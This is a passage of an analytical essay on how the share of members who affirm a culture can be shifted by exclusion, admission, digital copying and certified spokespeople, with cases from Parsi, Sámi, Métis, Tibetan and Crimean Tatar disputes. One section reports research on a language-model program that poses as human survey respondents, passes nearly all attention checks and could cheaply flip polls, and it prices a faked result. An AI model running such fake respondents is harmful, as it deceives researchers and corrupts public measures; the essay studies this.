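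The judges finished hearing the case on 14 May 2026 and had not ruled by late November. The New Indian Express' *Sabarimala case* reports that one of them, Justice B. V. Nagarathna, indicated on 25 November that the judgment would probably come by 18 December. Others are waiting for it, including Dina Budhraja, who also married a Hindu without changing her faith and has petitioned for the Parsi council in Nagpur to treat her as it would treat a man (Telangana Today, *SC defers hearing on Parsi woman's rights plea pending constitution bench verdict*, 2026).

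If the court objects only to unequal treatment, a community could comply by also excluding men who marry out. The Knanaya Catholics of Kerala already exclude both men and women. Onmanorama's *Supreme Court's Sabarimala verdict due before Christmas* (2026) reports that one man they excluded, Biju Uthup, has been fighting his church since 1989, when it refused him a marriage certificate because his maternal grandmother had married a Catholic from outside the community. Three courts have rejected the church's position, most recently the Kerala High Court, which found that the church had not shown marriage within the community to be a binding custom or an essential part of its religion. The Supreme Court has postponed the church's challenge until 5 January 2027.

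An agent that cared only about the affirmation share would have little reason to adopt the Parsi rule. Excluding people raises the share only if they are less likely to say yes than the average member. Gupta and Budhraja went to court for the right to attend Zoroastrian worship, so both would presumably say yes. Excluding women like them makes the community smaller and may lower the share. The rule is more plausibly an attempt to preserve a line of descent, and one can criticise it without supposing that anyone meant to manipulate a statistic.

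### Strict churches

In the cases discussed so far, exclusion has improved the figures without improving the culture. The economist Laurence Iannaccone theorized that it can do both. In *Sacrifice and stigma* (1992), he set out to explain why religions with odd dress codes, dietary rules and bans on ordinary pleasures often thrive, when one would expect people to prefer a religion that asks less of them.

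He treats religion as a club good, something that members produce together and outsiders don't get. Each member's benefit from a congregation depends on their own participation and on the others'. Singing, for example, is better in a full church with people who know the hymns. *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* (2014), a blog post about the theory, gives the example of early Christians, who had to nurse the sick and so could expect nursing when they fell ill.

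Such a group attracts free riders, who enjoy the company and the help but contribute little. The group can't easily measure enthusiasm and charge people for lacking it, but it can require something visible and burdensome, such as wearing strange clothes. People who get little from the group then leave, which is the screening effect. Those who stay put more time into the group, because life outside is less attractive when they can't drink with colleagues or dress like their neighbours. Economists call this second effect substitution.

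A simplified example shows both effects. A congregation has six committed members, who each contribute 4 hours a week, and four half-hearted ones, who each contribute 1 hour. The average is 2.8 hours. Let each person's net benefit be:

net benefit = (value placed on the group × average hours) − own hours − cost of the rules

The value is 3 for committed members and 1 for half-hearted ones. With no costly rules, a committed member's net benefit is 4.4 and a half-hearted member's is 1.8. The congregation then introduces a dress code that costs everyone 3. The four half-hearted members would now be better off outside the congregation, even if everyone else stayed, so they all leave. The average rises to 4 hours, and each committed member's net benefit becomes (3 × 4) − 4 − 3 = 5.

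The dress code itself is pure waste and nobody works any harder, so the average rises only because the membership has changed. The committed members who remain are still better off than before, because they have a better congregation. If substitution then leads each of them to contribute 5 hours, their net benefit rises to 7, and the total is 30 hours, compared with 28 when there were ten members.

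The benefit disappears if the rules are too harsh. Without substitution, a dress code that imposed a burden of more than 3.6 would leave the committed members worse off than they were at the start, but they would stay until the burden reached 8, above which everyone would leave. Between those two figures, the average contribution is still 4 hours and the congregation looks just as devoted, even though every member would have been better off without the rule.

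Evidence from surveys fits the theory fairly well. In a later paper, Iannaccone found that Americans in stricter denominations attended services more often, gave more of their income and had fewer ties outside the church. The surveys didn't follow the same people before and after a church became stricter, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from screening and how much from substitution. The anthropologist Richard Sosis and the psychologist Eric Bressler studied 83 American communes from the nineteenth century and found that religious communes that demanded more of their members tended to last longer. They found no such pattern among secular communes.

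Tamney (2005), in *Does Strictness Explain the Appeal of Working-Class Conservative Protestant Congregations?*, notes that published case studies of individual congregations don't support the idea that strictness makes them grow, though most of that research concerned middle-class congregations.

If Iannaccone is right, exclusion can do more than raise the average. Losing half-hearted members can improve what the remaining members produce together and lead them to contribute more. Any later rise in their commitment would count as attitude change in the decomposition of the average, and a defender of strict rules could fairly claim it as an achievement. The initial jump in the average when the half-hearted members leave would still be a composition effect.

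But strict rules select for commitment, which is different from agreement. The woman who thinks women should lead the ceremonies attends all of them, and she would probably accept a demanding dress code more readily than a member who says yes to every survey and rarely turns up. A strict rule might therefore keep the dissenters and drive away lukewarm supporters, which could lower the share of members who answer yes. An agent that expels people for answering no is selecting for agreement instead, and may lose some of the hardest-working members.

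The theory also doesn't support blood quantum. A dress code reveals commitment because people can choose whether to put up with it, but a child can't choose to have more Chippewa grandparents. A ban on marrying out is closer to Iannaccone's model, since people choose whom to marry, although Uthup's church turned him away because of his grandmother's choice.

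## Admitting people who will give the wanted answer

An agent can also raise the affirmation share by admitting people who will say yes. This takes more people than exclusion does (500 instead of 125 in the example community), but it will probably meet less resistance.

### What makes a convert compliant

A newcomer is a compliant convert if she is admitted because she is expected to give the wanted answer, even if she gives it sincerely. Suppose a woman married into the example community, spent ten years learning its language and loves its ceremonies. She is an ordinary new member if the elders admit her for those years of learning, but a compliant convert if an agent admits her because it predicts that she will say yes.

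Interviewing newcomers to check their sincerity will therefore not expose the method. Suppose 600 outsiders meet the community's published conditions for joining, and 500 of them would say yes. If the agent admits all 600, the share rises from 70% to 75%, because 1,200 of 1,600 members now say yes. If it admits only the 500, the share rises to 80%, or 1,200 of 1,500. The newcomers who say yes are sincere in both cases, so only the 100 qualified applicants who never heard back could show that anything was wrong.

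Admission is also hard to challenge because it looks generous. Newcomers are usually pleased, unlike expelled members, who have a grievance and can often name the person responsible. Existing members each lose a little of their say, but anyone who objects has to tell a sincere person that they don't belong.

### The Sámi electoral roll in Finland

People in Finland have argued for decades about who should be admitted to the electoral roll of the Sámi Parliament. The Sámi are an Indigenous people of northern Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia. In 2018 the Finnish government told the United Nations that about 10,000 Sámi lived in Finland and about 6,000 of them were on the roll. The Sámi Parliament has 21 members and looks after Sámi language and culture. Finnish authorities must negotiate with it over matters such as mining claims, state land and schooling in the Sámi homeland, but they can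 go ahead if it doesn't take up the offer to negotiate.

The Sámi Parliament Act of 1995 let people onto the roll if they considered themselves Sámi and met at least one of three conditions:

- They, a parent or a grandparent had learned Sámi as a first language.
- They descended from someone whom a land, tax or population register listed as a mountain, forest or fishing "Lapp", an old word for the Sámi.
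- At least one of their parents had been, or could have been, on the roll.

A person's own claim was necessary but not sufficient, and no existing member had to agree, so this is neither the liberal rule nor a consent rule. Faktalavvu's *A Small Guide to the Sámi Definition in Finland* (2018) points out that the rule, often called the Sámi definition, only set the conditions for voting, and that a person can be Sámi without being on the roll.

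The second condition caused the most trouble. It set no limit on how many generations back the registered ancestor could be, and the Sámi Parliament never accepted it, arguing that the old registers recorded how people made a living rather than their ethnicity.

Before the 2015 election, 182 people whom the Sámi Parliament had refused to register appealed to Finland's Supreme Administrative Court. On 30 September the court put 93 of them on the roll. According to Sámi petitioners who later complained to the UN, at least 53 of these rulings relied on an "overall consideration" of the person's situation and did not show that the person met any of the three conditions. Some of the others qualified through a relative whom the court had admitted on the same basis in 2011.

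The court agreed that one appellant met none of the conditions, but she had shown a strong devotion to Sámi language and culture, and the court decided that she should count as Sámi. In two other cases, siblings with the same family history received opposite rulings. Tiina Sanila-Aikio, then president of the Sámi Parliament, said the only difference between their appeals was how each sibling described identifying as Sámi.

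The Sámi Parliament's Executive Board thought the new voters had distorted the result and called another election. The court overruled the Board in January 2016, so the result stood.

### The case for calling it dilution

Sanila-Aikio complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a treaty on civil and political rights. Finland replied that she hadn't shown how the rulings affected her directly, since she and every other Sámi voter could still vote.

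The UN Human Rights Committee rejected this defence in November 2018, in its *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5(4) of the Optional Protocol* (2019). It reasoned that an Indigenous people exercises some political rights collectively, so diluting its vote can harm each member. It found that the court had departed from an interpretation of the law that the Sámi accepted, and had not used reasonable and objective criteria. In most cases the court had considered whether a person's own opinion of being Sámi was "strong". The committee concluded that Finland had violated Sanila-Aikio's right to take part in public affairs, whether that right was read alone or together with her rights as a member of a minority.

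The UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination reached a similar conclusion in its *Opinion adopted by the Committee under article 14 of the Convention* (2022). Finland argued that the court had used its overall consideration only when there was some sign that a person met a condition but the evidence was incomplete. The committee answered that this still let strong self-identification make up for missing proof. It found that the rulings could "artificially modify the electoral constituency" and had violated the petitioners' political rights. But it also found that the petitioners had not shown that the rulings had already harmed their economic, social or cultural rights, and that, since they had taken no part in the court cases, the court had not treated them unequally.

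The petitioners feared that the newcomers would side with the Finnish state on land issues. In a concurring opinion in the Human Rights Committee's case, Olivier de Frouville cited two claims from a related complaint. One was that self-identification alone could add as many as 512,000 people to the roll, about 85 times the number already on it. The other, which Finland had not disputed, was that groups opposed to the Sámi were helping non-Sámi people apply because of the economic interests at stake.

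More recent research supports part of this account. Tiina Jääskeläinen studied land disputes in the region from 2015 to 2025 for her doctoral thesis at Hanken School of Economics. According to the school's press release, *Uusi tutkimus viittaa siihen, että saamelaisuuteen liittyviä kiistoja Suomessa tuettiin tarkoituksella* (Svenska handelshögskolan, 2026), she found that municipalities, large political parties and business lobbies had backed a movement for a wider definition of Sámi. Many of these backers had interests in land that the Sámi use for herding reindeer. She told Demokraatti (2026) that she had expected mining companies to support the movement openly, but that they had avoided taking sides and used the local quarrels to win acceptance for their projects.

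### The case for calling it exclusion

Many people who couldn't get onto the roll say that they are Sámi and that the Sámi Parliament has wrongly excluded them. They can point out that Finland's schools taught in Finnish for generations and that many parents stopped speaking Sámi to their children. The families who lost the language first therefore have the most trouble meeting a condition based on language. The Forest Sámi, who lived further south than most other Sámi, spoke Kemi Sámi, which died out in the nineteenth century. Some of their descendants may have no Sámi speaker among their great-grandparents, and their best evidence may be an entry in an old tax register. For her 2012 thesis on "non-status Sámi", the education researcher Erika Sarivaara interviewed people of Sámi descent who were not on the roll. Some had learned the language as adults and used it at work or with their own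 children.

The court also had reason to think it was following international advice. In 2009 the same UN racial discrimination committee had told Finland that its approach to who counts as Sámi was too restrictive and that it should give more weight to how individuals identify. The court relied on this advice in 2011. The committee said only later, in 2012, that the court had given too little weight to the Sámi people's right to determine their own membership.

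The court rejected 89 of the appeals in 2015, and some of the people it accepted had ordinary evidence. In *ECLI:FI:KHO:2019:89* (2019), the Supreme Administrative Court of Finland refused the Sámi Parliament's request to annul one of the 2015 admissions. It explained that the person's great-grandmother had learned Sámi as her first language, so the person's mother could have been on the roll, which was enough under the third condition. The court had not used an overall consideration when it admitted this person.

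None of the 93 took part in the UN proceedings, although the decisions concerned their right to vote. On 1 July 2019, after the Human Rights Committee published its views, the Sámi Parliament's election committee removed all 93 from the roll. One of them appealed, and the court reversed that person's removal. Finland told the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination that several of the 93, including elected members of the Sámi Parliament, had asked the government about their legal protection.

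Four members of the Sámi Parliament had meanwhile published a statement calling the Human Rights Committee's decision biased and saying that the Sámi still needed the court's protection. The petitioners replied that the state had divided the Sámi, and that some Sámi had understandably become less determined and tried to work with the local Finnish majority. Leaders could give this explanation for almost any dissent, whether or not it is true.

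In the 2023 election the Sámi Parliament again left out people whom final court rulings had entitled to vote. The court annulled the election in March 2024 and, as The Barents Observer reported, ordered 72 people onto the roll for a new election. In *Finland renews human rights violations*, the Saami Council accused the court of forcing people who weren't Sámi onto the roll. But the Parliamentary Ombudsman of Finland's *Reprimands to the Sámi Parliament and its Executive Board and legal secretary* (2026) concluded that the exclusions were unlawful and had affected the result. The deputy ombudsman considered the officials less blameworthy because they had relied on the UN bodies' recommendations, and because the court had changed its interpretation after the Human Rights Committee's views. She also proposed that the Ministry of Justice look into how to protect the rights and culture of the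 Forest Sámi and the Inari Sámi.

The UN racial discrimination committee allowed for complaints like these. It said that an Indigenous people may determine its own membership but may not exclude voters arbitrarily or in violation of human rights law, and that state courts may legitimately check whether it has done so.

### The new law

The Sámi Parliament approved a revised act in November 2022 by 15 votes to 3, with one abstention. Finland's national parliament passed it on 19 June 2025 by 150 votes to 27, with 22 members absent. Demokraatti reports that every member from Lapland who voted opposed the change. The act came into force on 1 August 2025, according to *Ehdotus oikeusministeriön asetukseksi saamelaiskäräjien vaaleissa noudatettavasta menettelystä annetun oikeusministeriön asetuksen muuttamisesta*, a Ministry of Justice memo by Jokinen (2026).

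Applicants must still consider themselves Sámi, but now they must meet one of two conditions, which appear on the application form, Saamelaiskäräjät's *Hakemus merkitsemisestä vuoden 2027 saamelaiskäräjävaalien vaaliluetteloon* (2026):

- They, a parent, a grandparent or a great-grandparent learned Sámi as a first language.
- At least one parent is or has been on the roll for an election held on or after 1 January 2027.

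The condition based on old registers no longer applies. An independent board now hears appeals first, and any further appeal to the Supreme Administrative Court requires that court's permission.

The second condition has a start date, so a place on an earlier roll no longer helps anyone's children qualify. The Sámi Parliament will check everyone on the 2024 roll against the new conditions. People who meet them stay on without applying, and new applicants had until 30 September 2026 to send in the form. Some of the people the court admitted may well stay on, since the great-grandmother in the 2019 case would meet the new language condition directly.

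After 2027, the right to join can pass from parent to child indefinitely, even in a family that no longer speaks Sámi. Suppose two cousins have the same Sámi-speaking great-great-grandmother and no later ancestor whose first language was Sámi. One cousin's father registers for the 2027 election and the other's never does. The first cousin can join and the second can't, though their ancestry gives them equal claims.

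When the Finnish parliament debated the law, one member feared that the new appeals body would throw out people who didn't fit the prevailing view. Parliament attached a statement requiring the government to monitor the law's effects on Sámi self-determination and on different groups, and to propose changes if necessary (Riksdagen, 2025).

### What 93 voters could change

Nothing in these proceedings shows that the 93 were compliant converts. The court said it was applying the law, and no evidence suggests that the judges chose people for how they would vote or answer a survey. Some of the movement's backers may have wanted more voters who would side with them over land. That would give them a reason to encourage applications, but it wouldn't explain why any particular person applied or why the court admitted them.

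Which people an actor wants admitted also depends on its aim. A man who has just joined the roll might tell a survey that he is Sámi but that the culture in its present form, with its opposition to mining, isn't his. A mining lobby would be glad to have him as a voter, but an agent trying to raise the affirmation share would rather keep him out.

Judging applicants by how strongly they identify with the culture can raise a self-identification measure even if no judge is trying to raise it. If two siblings have the same ancestry and the judges admit only the one who describes a stronger attachment, members' average attachment will tend to be higher than if the judges had admitted both or neither.

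Adding 93 people would have little effect on a national average. If 70% of the other 5,907 people on a roll of 6,000 affirmed the identity, the share would be 70.5% if all 93 newcomers said yes and 68.9% if they all said no. An election is more sensitive to small numbers of people. Sanila-Aikio estimated that the new voters decided at least two of the 21 seats in 2015, but conceded that this was speculative because the ballot is secret. Finland maintained that nobody could measure the effect objectively. Three eligible voters are enough to nominate a candidate, and The Barents Observer's *Sámi Parliament repeat election started* reported that the 2024 ruling made two nominations possible in the repeat election.

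### Self-declared Indigenous identity in Canada

In its reasoning about the Sámi, the Human Rights Committee draws on *Lovelace v. Canada*, which it decided in 1981. Sandra Lovelace was a Maliseet woman who lost her legal status as an Indian when she married a man without it, though men who married women without status kept theirs. The committee found that Canada had denied her the right to enjoy her culture with her own people. Canada changed the law in 1985, and more than 100,000 people gained or regained status over the following years.

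Canada's census is much more open than its register of status Indians. People can report that they are First Nations, Métis or Inuit without proving it to anyone. The Métis descend from unions between Indigenous women and European fur traders, and many Métis organisations trace the nation to communities that formed around the Red River, in what is now Manitoba. Statistics Canada's figures show rapid growth:

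| Census | All Indigenous people | Métis |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 1,172,790 | about 390,000 |
| 2016 | 1,673,785 | 587,545 |
| 2021 | 1,807,250 | 624,220 |

The Métis population grew by about half between 2006 and 2016, or roughly 4% a year, which is faster than births alone could plausibly explain. It more than doubled in Quebec and the Atlantic provinces. Statistics Canada attributes the overall growth partly to births and longer lives and partly to people newly reporting an Indigenous identity. In the earlier decomposition, much of the increase is an entry effect, although most of the entrants already lived in Canada.

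The sociologist Darryl Leroux argues in *Distorted Descent* (2019) that many new claims to Indigenous identity in eastern Canada have little basis. He studied genealogy forums and the records of new Métis organisations in Quebec and elsewhere. Many members based their claim on one Indigenous woman from the seventeenth century, and large numbers of French Canadians descend from the same few women. An ancestor ten generations back contributes 1/1,024 of a person's ancestry under the blood quantum formula. Leroux also found that some of the organisations grew out of opposition to Indigenous hunting rights and land agreements. People who had campaigned against Indigenous rights later claimed to be Indigenous themselves, which would give them a say over those rights.

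Other scholars think this account is too sweeping. Michel Bouchard, Sébastien Malette and Guillaume Marcotte, in *Bois-Brûlés* (2020), use fur-trade records, travellers' reports and court files to argue that a Métis community existed in western Quebec in the nineteenth century. If they are right, insisting on a connection to Red River leaves out people with a real history. The state also cut many Canadians off from their families, including women like Lovelace and thousands of Indigenous children whom welfare agencies placed with white families from the 1950s to the 1980s. When such a person first ticks "First Nations" at fifty, they may be recovering an old identity that the census records as new.

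Canada's Supreme Court addressed the question in *R. v. Powley* (2003), which concerned a father and son who had shot a moose in Ontario without a licence. The court held that a person claiming a Métis right to hunt must identify as Métis, have an ancestral connection to a historic Métis community, and be accepted by the community that exists today. The acceptance requirement adds something like a consent rule to self-identification. Applying it requires knowing which community's acceptance counts, and the eastern organisations and their critics disagree about that.

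After Canada agreed to recognise the Qalipu Mi'kmaq First Nation, a landless band on the island of Newfoundland, applications quickly exceeded expectations. More than 100,000 people applied to join, about a fifth of the province's population. The band had already enrolled over 20,000 founding members when it and the federal government tightened the membership conditions in 2013. The review that followed accepted about 18,000 people and removed some 10,000 existing members. Some saw this as a belated check on opportunists, but some of the people removed had brothers or sisters who remained members, sometimes because the siblings had kept better paperwork.

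### Members made by copying

All of these people existed before anyone considered admitting them. A culture also creates new members, mostly by having children, but nobody can ensure that a child will still identify with it at forty. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) and *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman consider what would happen if somebody could. Both papers discuss minds that run on computers and might deserve moral consideration as people do.

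Human populations take decades to double, but a digital mind could be copied as fast as someone could supply the hardware, and each copy would start with the original's memories and opinions. Democracies now let people have as many children as they like and give every adult one vote. Bostrom and Shulman argue that democracies could not extend both principles unchanged to digital minds, because whoever could afford the most copies could outvote everyone else. They think societies would need new arrangements, such as limits on copying or on the influence copies bring, but they don't conclude that digital minds should have no political rights.

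Suppose the example community has accepted one digital member, who says yes. If that mind and each of its copies can be copied once an hour, there will be 512 after nine hours. The community will then have 1,211 yeses among 1,511 members and pass the test at just over 80%. Reaching 99% would take 29,000 copies and less than fifteen hours, while a human community would need to find 29,000 willing outsiders.

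Each copy could answer honestly, because it would remember growing up in the community and would miss it if expelled. The community could let all copies of one mind share a single vote, which would return the affirmation share to 70%. But an agent could respond by making minds that aren't copies, each with its own personality and an equally firm love of the culture. Even exact copies would become different people after living apart for several years, and it would then seem unfair to make a hundred of them share one vote.

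This argument depends on digital minds that can really belong to a culture. Nobody has shown that any existing AI system is such a mind. A measure taken by online survey could be manipulated much sooner, because that only requires answers that look as if they came from members.

### Survey respondents who do not exist

In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood describes a program he built that takes online surveys while posing as a person, using a language model to choose its answers. The program gives each invented respondent an age, income, education and place of residence, and keeps the answers consistent with them. It also imitates a person's reading time, mouse movements and typing, including mistakes and corrections.

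Survey companies use attention checks to catch careless people and simple bots, for example by telling respondents to select a particular option. Westwood's program passed 99.8% of 6,000 such checks. He also calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses, at about five cents each, would have been enough to change the leader in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election. Those polls were close, so most survey results would be harder to reverse. The experiment also doesn't show how many fake respondents are already taking real surveys.

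At that price, the 500 extra yeses the example community needs would cost about $25 if it measured its affirmation share through an open online survey that let anyone claim to be a member. Each invented person would be presented as one ordinary member, which differs from having a language model generate answers on behalf of a whole group. Unlike the people on the Sámi roll or in the Canadian census, invented people have no views about the culture, so even generous admission rules give no reason to count them.

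Real respondents sometimes submit machine-written answers too. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero (2025) surveyed people on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants, and about a third said they had used a language model to help with open-ended survey questions. The researchers also compared model-generated answers with answers people wrote before ChatGPT came out, and found the models' answers more alike and more positive, especially about social groups. A member who asks a chatbot to describe what the culture means to them may therefore submit a warmer answer than they would have written themselves, and checking that the member exists would not reveal this.

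## Certifying who speaks for a culture

An agent can also leave membership unchanged and get an outside authority, such as a government or whoever commissioned the measure, to accept a certified spokesperson's answer as everyone's. All 1,000 people in the example community stay members and keep their opinions, but the roll of people whose answers count shrinks to the spokespeople the authority recognises.

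### Ten people instead of a thousand

To report a share of 80%, the agent needs a panel of ten people, eight of whom say yes, which is easy to find in the example community. The agent can report any multiple of 10% with a panel of ten, and 0% or 100% with a single spokesperson. Certification takes at most ten people, who only have to answer honestly, compared with the 100 people needed for persuasion, the method that involves the next fewest.

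Choosing the panel at random doesn't help if the agent can draw another. When 70% of members say yes, a random panel of ten has about a 38% chance of including at least eight who say yes. An agent that draws three panels and reports only the best one will pass the test about 76% of the time.

Certifying a panel also requires less power over the members than expelling them does. The agent only needs the result's readers to accept the panel, and the other 990 members may never learn that anyone has spoken for them.

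Many uses of spokespeople are reasonable. A government that wants to discuss a mine with an Indigenous people can't negotiate with thousands of individuals, and Finland's Sámi Parliament exists partly for this reason. But it is hard to tell a spokesperson the group would accept from one who merely suits the authority.

### Representation as a claim

*The Representative Claim* (2006), by the political theorist Michael Saward, treats representation as a claim that somebody makes and that others can reject. Political theorists used to treat it mainly as a fact that an election establishes. In Saward's account, a maker puts forward a subject, the would-be representative, who stands for an object, the group as the maker describes it. The referent is the actual people behind that description. The maker offers the claim to an audience.

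In one of Saward's examples, a member of parliament tells a constituency that he or she embodies its interests. Voters can then dispute the claim, which Saward calls "reading back". Before Britain's 2005 election, the Conservative leader Michael Howard depicted the British people as deeply concerned about immigration, but the vote didn't substantially support this.

A certified spokesperson speaks mainly to the authority, so members have less chance to respond to the claims made about them. Saward warns that a claim can silence the people it describes by appropriating their voice. He also thinks it can help them, because a group named in public can use that identity to object. In *What's going on in representation*, he suggests asking what the people concerned think of a claim and whether they have a chance to make counter-claims.

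In *Speaking for Others*, the philosopher Wendy Salkin describes informal political representatives, who speak or act for a group on public matters without having been elected or selected by a systematic procedure. An audience gives them this role by treating them as the group's voice. It might attribute their statements to the group, rely on their account of what the group's members want, or invite them to a meeting in the members' place. A person can become a representative in this way without the group's permission and without intending to.

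In *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives*, Salkin (2021) gives the example of Martin Luther King during the Montgomery bus boycott. On 8 December 1955, the fourth day of the boycott, King and other organisers met the city's leaders. The mayor asked who the spokesman was, everyone looked at King, and the mayor told him to come forward. King also had the boycotters' support, but people can become informal political representatives without wanting the role or even knowing they have it.

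In Salkin's account, representation becomes more formal as it gains a regular way to authorise representatives, a clearly defined membership, a regular way to hold representatives to account, and written rules for the relationship. An elected tribal council may have all of these, while a well-known novelist may have none. An authority could certify either, so an observer can learn from certification whom the authority listens to, but not whether the members chose that representative or could remove them.

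Permission from the group still matters morally. Salkin argues that only representatives with the group's authorisation can make concessions on its behalf. She also holds that an audience shouldn't treat someone as speaking for a group unless it has concluded that:

- it is reasonable to believe the person has the necessary knowledge;
- the person is willing;
- the group has authorised the person, or would do so;
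- no presumption against treating the person this way remains unanswered.

She admits that these conditions are difficult to meet. A representative who met them would still have to answer the right question. If the authority asks an honest representative of the example community whether its members recognise the culture as theirs, the representative should reply that about seven in ten do. If the authority instead records the representative's own yes as the community's answer, the measure will be 100%, however well the community chose its representative.

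### The recognition of Tibetan lamas

Tibetan Buddhists believe that certain lamas are reborn and that senior monks can identify the child each lama has become. The Dalai Lama is the most prominent of these lamas, followed by the Panchen Lama. Each has traditionally helped recognise the other's reincarnation, so whoever chooses a Panchen Lama may also gain influence over who becomes Dalai Lama.

On 14 May 1995, the Dalai Lama, who had lived in exile in India since 1959, recognised a six-year-old boy in Tibet, Gedhun Choekyi Nyima, as the 11th Panchen Lama. According to USCIRF, the US government's commission on international religious freedom, Chinese authorities abducted the boy and his family three days later and announced their own choice of Panchen Lama on 29 November. China's cabinet, the State Council, had declared the Dalai Lama's announcement "illegal and invalid", according to *UN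 committee recommends independent expert to visit boy* by the CECC, a US commission that monitors human rights in China.

According to Human Rights Watch's *China/Tibet*, the authorities still used monks, forcing another group of them to identify a different child, Gyaltsen Norbu, as the reincarnation. They also detained the abbot who had led the original search and arrested more than 30 monks from his monastery. Chinese officials have described the first boy as a normal schoolboy who doesn't want to be disturbed, but he hasn't appeared in public since 1995.

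In 2007 the government turned this power into a general procedure. The State Administration for Religious Affairs' *Management Measures for the Reincarnation of Living Buddhas in Tibetan Buddhism* (2007) took effect on 1 September of that year. "Living Buddha" is the Chinese government's term for a reincarnated lama. The procedure has several stages:

1. A registered monastery or local Buddhist association applies for permission to look for a reincarnation. A city government or a higher one can rule out reincarnations in its area altogether.
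2. The application goes up to provincial religious officials. For more influential lamas it goes to the provincial government or the national religious affairs administration, and for the most influential to the State Council.
3. A search team looks for the child under an official guidance team. Nobody else may search for or recognise one.
4. For lineages that have historically drawn lots from a golden urn, officials must use the urn unless the government grants an exemption.
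5. The government approves the child, and a state-recognised Buddhist association issues a "living Buddha permit". Provincial officials later approve the plan for the child's training.

The rules also require a majority of local believers to request the reincarnation, but give no method for counting that majority. They forbid foreign organisations and individuals to interfere, which excludes the exiled Dalai Lama.

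The government says it is protecting believers and an established tradition. The Qing emperors introduced the golden urn in the 1790s, and China regards central approval as part of Tibetan Buddhist custom. When the rules came out, Xinhua's *Reincarnation of living Buddha needs gov't approval* (2007) quoted officials who called them a step towards institutionalising the management of reincarnation. Xinhua's *Rule on living Buddhas aids religious freedom* (2007) reported "staunch and extensive support" from Tibetan Buddhist circles and believers. No count was given for this support, or for the majority that the rules require. CECC's *New Legal Measures Assert Unprecedented Control Over Tibetan Buddhist Reincarnation* (2008) predicted that the measures could make Tibetan Buddhism in China less substantial as an institution and more fully managed by the state.

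The same dispute now concerns the next Dalai Lama. In *Statement Affirming the Continuation of the Institution of Dalai Lama*, issued on 2 July 2025, the Dalai Lama (2025) announced that the institution would continue after him. He gave the Gaden Phodrang Trust, which belongs to his office, sole authority to recognise his successor. The trust is to consult the heads of the Tibetan Buddhist traditions and follow past practice. He explained that religious leaders, the exile parliament and Buddhists in several countries had asked him to continue the institution, as had Tibetans in Tibet through various channels.

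Beijing rejected the declaration immediately, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The Dalai Lama's Succession*. The Australia Tibet Council's *UN Experts Raise Alarm* reported that UN human rights experts had written to China about its succession rules and the missing Panchen Lama, in a letter that became public that September.

Both sides have been gathering support. The exile government, the Central Tibetan Administration, cites about 150 resolutions and statements against Chinese interference and claims the support of more than 38 countries, according to NDTV's *Tibetan Government-in-Exile Tells World*. It calls Gyaltsen Norbu a proxy for the Chinese state and, according to Outlook India's *Dalai Lama Succession*, is preparing for rival claims to the succession. In November 2026 the US commission urged Congress to recognise the trust as the only legitimate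 authority and to reject any successor China installs (PTI, *Open Channel With India On Succession Contingency Planning To The Dalai Lama*, 2026).

If Congress agrees, the United States would also be certifying a spokesperson, though the two cases aren't equivalent. The trust's authority comes from the lama whose succession is in question and from a tradition that many Tibetans accept, while China's depends on a permit system and on having removed the other candidate. But the Dalai Lama didn't hold a vote, and letters and private messages don't show what share of Tibetans agree with him. A free survey inside Tibet might show this, but the authorities there ban even pictures of him and of the boy he recognised.

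A state can use a religious leader it has certified to promote its policies. Tibetan Review's *China's Panchen presides over a symposium on promoting 'ethnic unity'* (2026) reports that Gyaltsen Norbu, China's Panchen Lama, presided over the symposium in western Tibet on 17 October 2026. A law promoting ethnic unity had come into force in July, and the Tibetan exile government considers it one of the gravest threats Tibetan identity has faced. Someone who counted the Panchen Lama's position as the Tibetan one would conclude that Tibetans supported the policy, without having asked any other Tibetan.

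### The ban on the Crimean Tatar Mejlis

An authority can also withdraw recognition from a body that gives unwelcome answers. Stalin deported the Crimean Tatars from Crimea in 1944, and many returned from the late 1980s onwards. In 1991 their elected assembly, the Qurultay, created the Mejlis to represent them between its sessions. The Mejlis opposed Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, and the Russian authorities soon barred its best-known leaders from the peninsula.

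On 26 April 2016, Crimea's Russian-controlled supreme court banned the Mejlis as an extremist organisation, and Russia's Supreme Court upheld the ban that September. Officials meanwhile worked with Crimean Tatar organisations that accepted Russian rule, including the Qırım movement, whose founder, Remzi Ilyasov, had been a senior member of the Mejlis.

Ukraine took Russia to the International Court of Justice in 2017, partly under the international convention against racial discrimination. That April, the court provisionally ordered Russia not to limit the Crimean Tatars' ability to keep their representative institutions, including the Mejlis, but Russia kept its ban on that body.

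In its final judgment, on 31 January 2024, the court held that Russia had violated the 2017 order by maintaining the ban on the Mejlis. But it rejected the claim that the ban was racial discrimination, because it wasn't convinced that Russia had imposed it because of the members' ethnic origin rather than the political activities of some of the leaders. The court also concluded that the Mejlis was neither the only nor the main institution representing Crimean Tatars, since Russia hadn't banned the Qurultay.

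An agent could exploit that reasoning. If a people has several institutions, an authority could ban the one that disagrees, point to those that remain, and accept their answers as the people's. The number of people in the group wouldn't change, and the ban might not count as discrimination against the group. A Qurultay that can't meet freely in Crimea is also a poor substitute for a working executive. But the court had to decide whether Russia had breached a particular treaty, a narrower question than who speaks for the Crimean Tatars.

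### When outsiders prefer the dissenters

The Crimean Tatars who worked with Russia may have been sincere, and some had criticised the Mejlis for years before the annexation. Calling the Mejlis the authentic voice of the people and its rivals collaborators would treat disagreement with the majority as proof of disloyalty.

The legal scholar David Schraub studies what he calls dissident minorities, members of a marginalised group who disagree with most of the group about something it considers vital to its survival or equality. His main examples are Black conservatives in the United States and Jewish anti-Zionists. Disagreement on a lesser subject doesn't qualify. For instance, most American Jews support abortion rights, but those who don't are rarely accused of betraying their people.

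According to Schraub, other members insult a group's dissenters as traitors, and the group's own account of its identity may leave them out. But outsiders who find the dissenters' opinions convenient often give them far more influence than their numbers would suggest. An outsider accused of prejudice can point to a member of the group who disagrees with the accusation. This proves very little, because almost any large group contains someone who holds almost any opinion.

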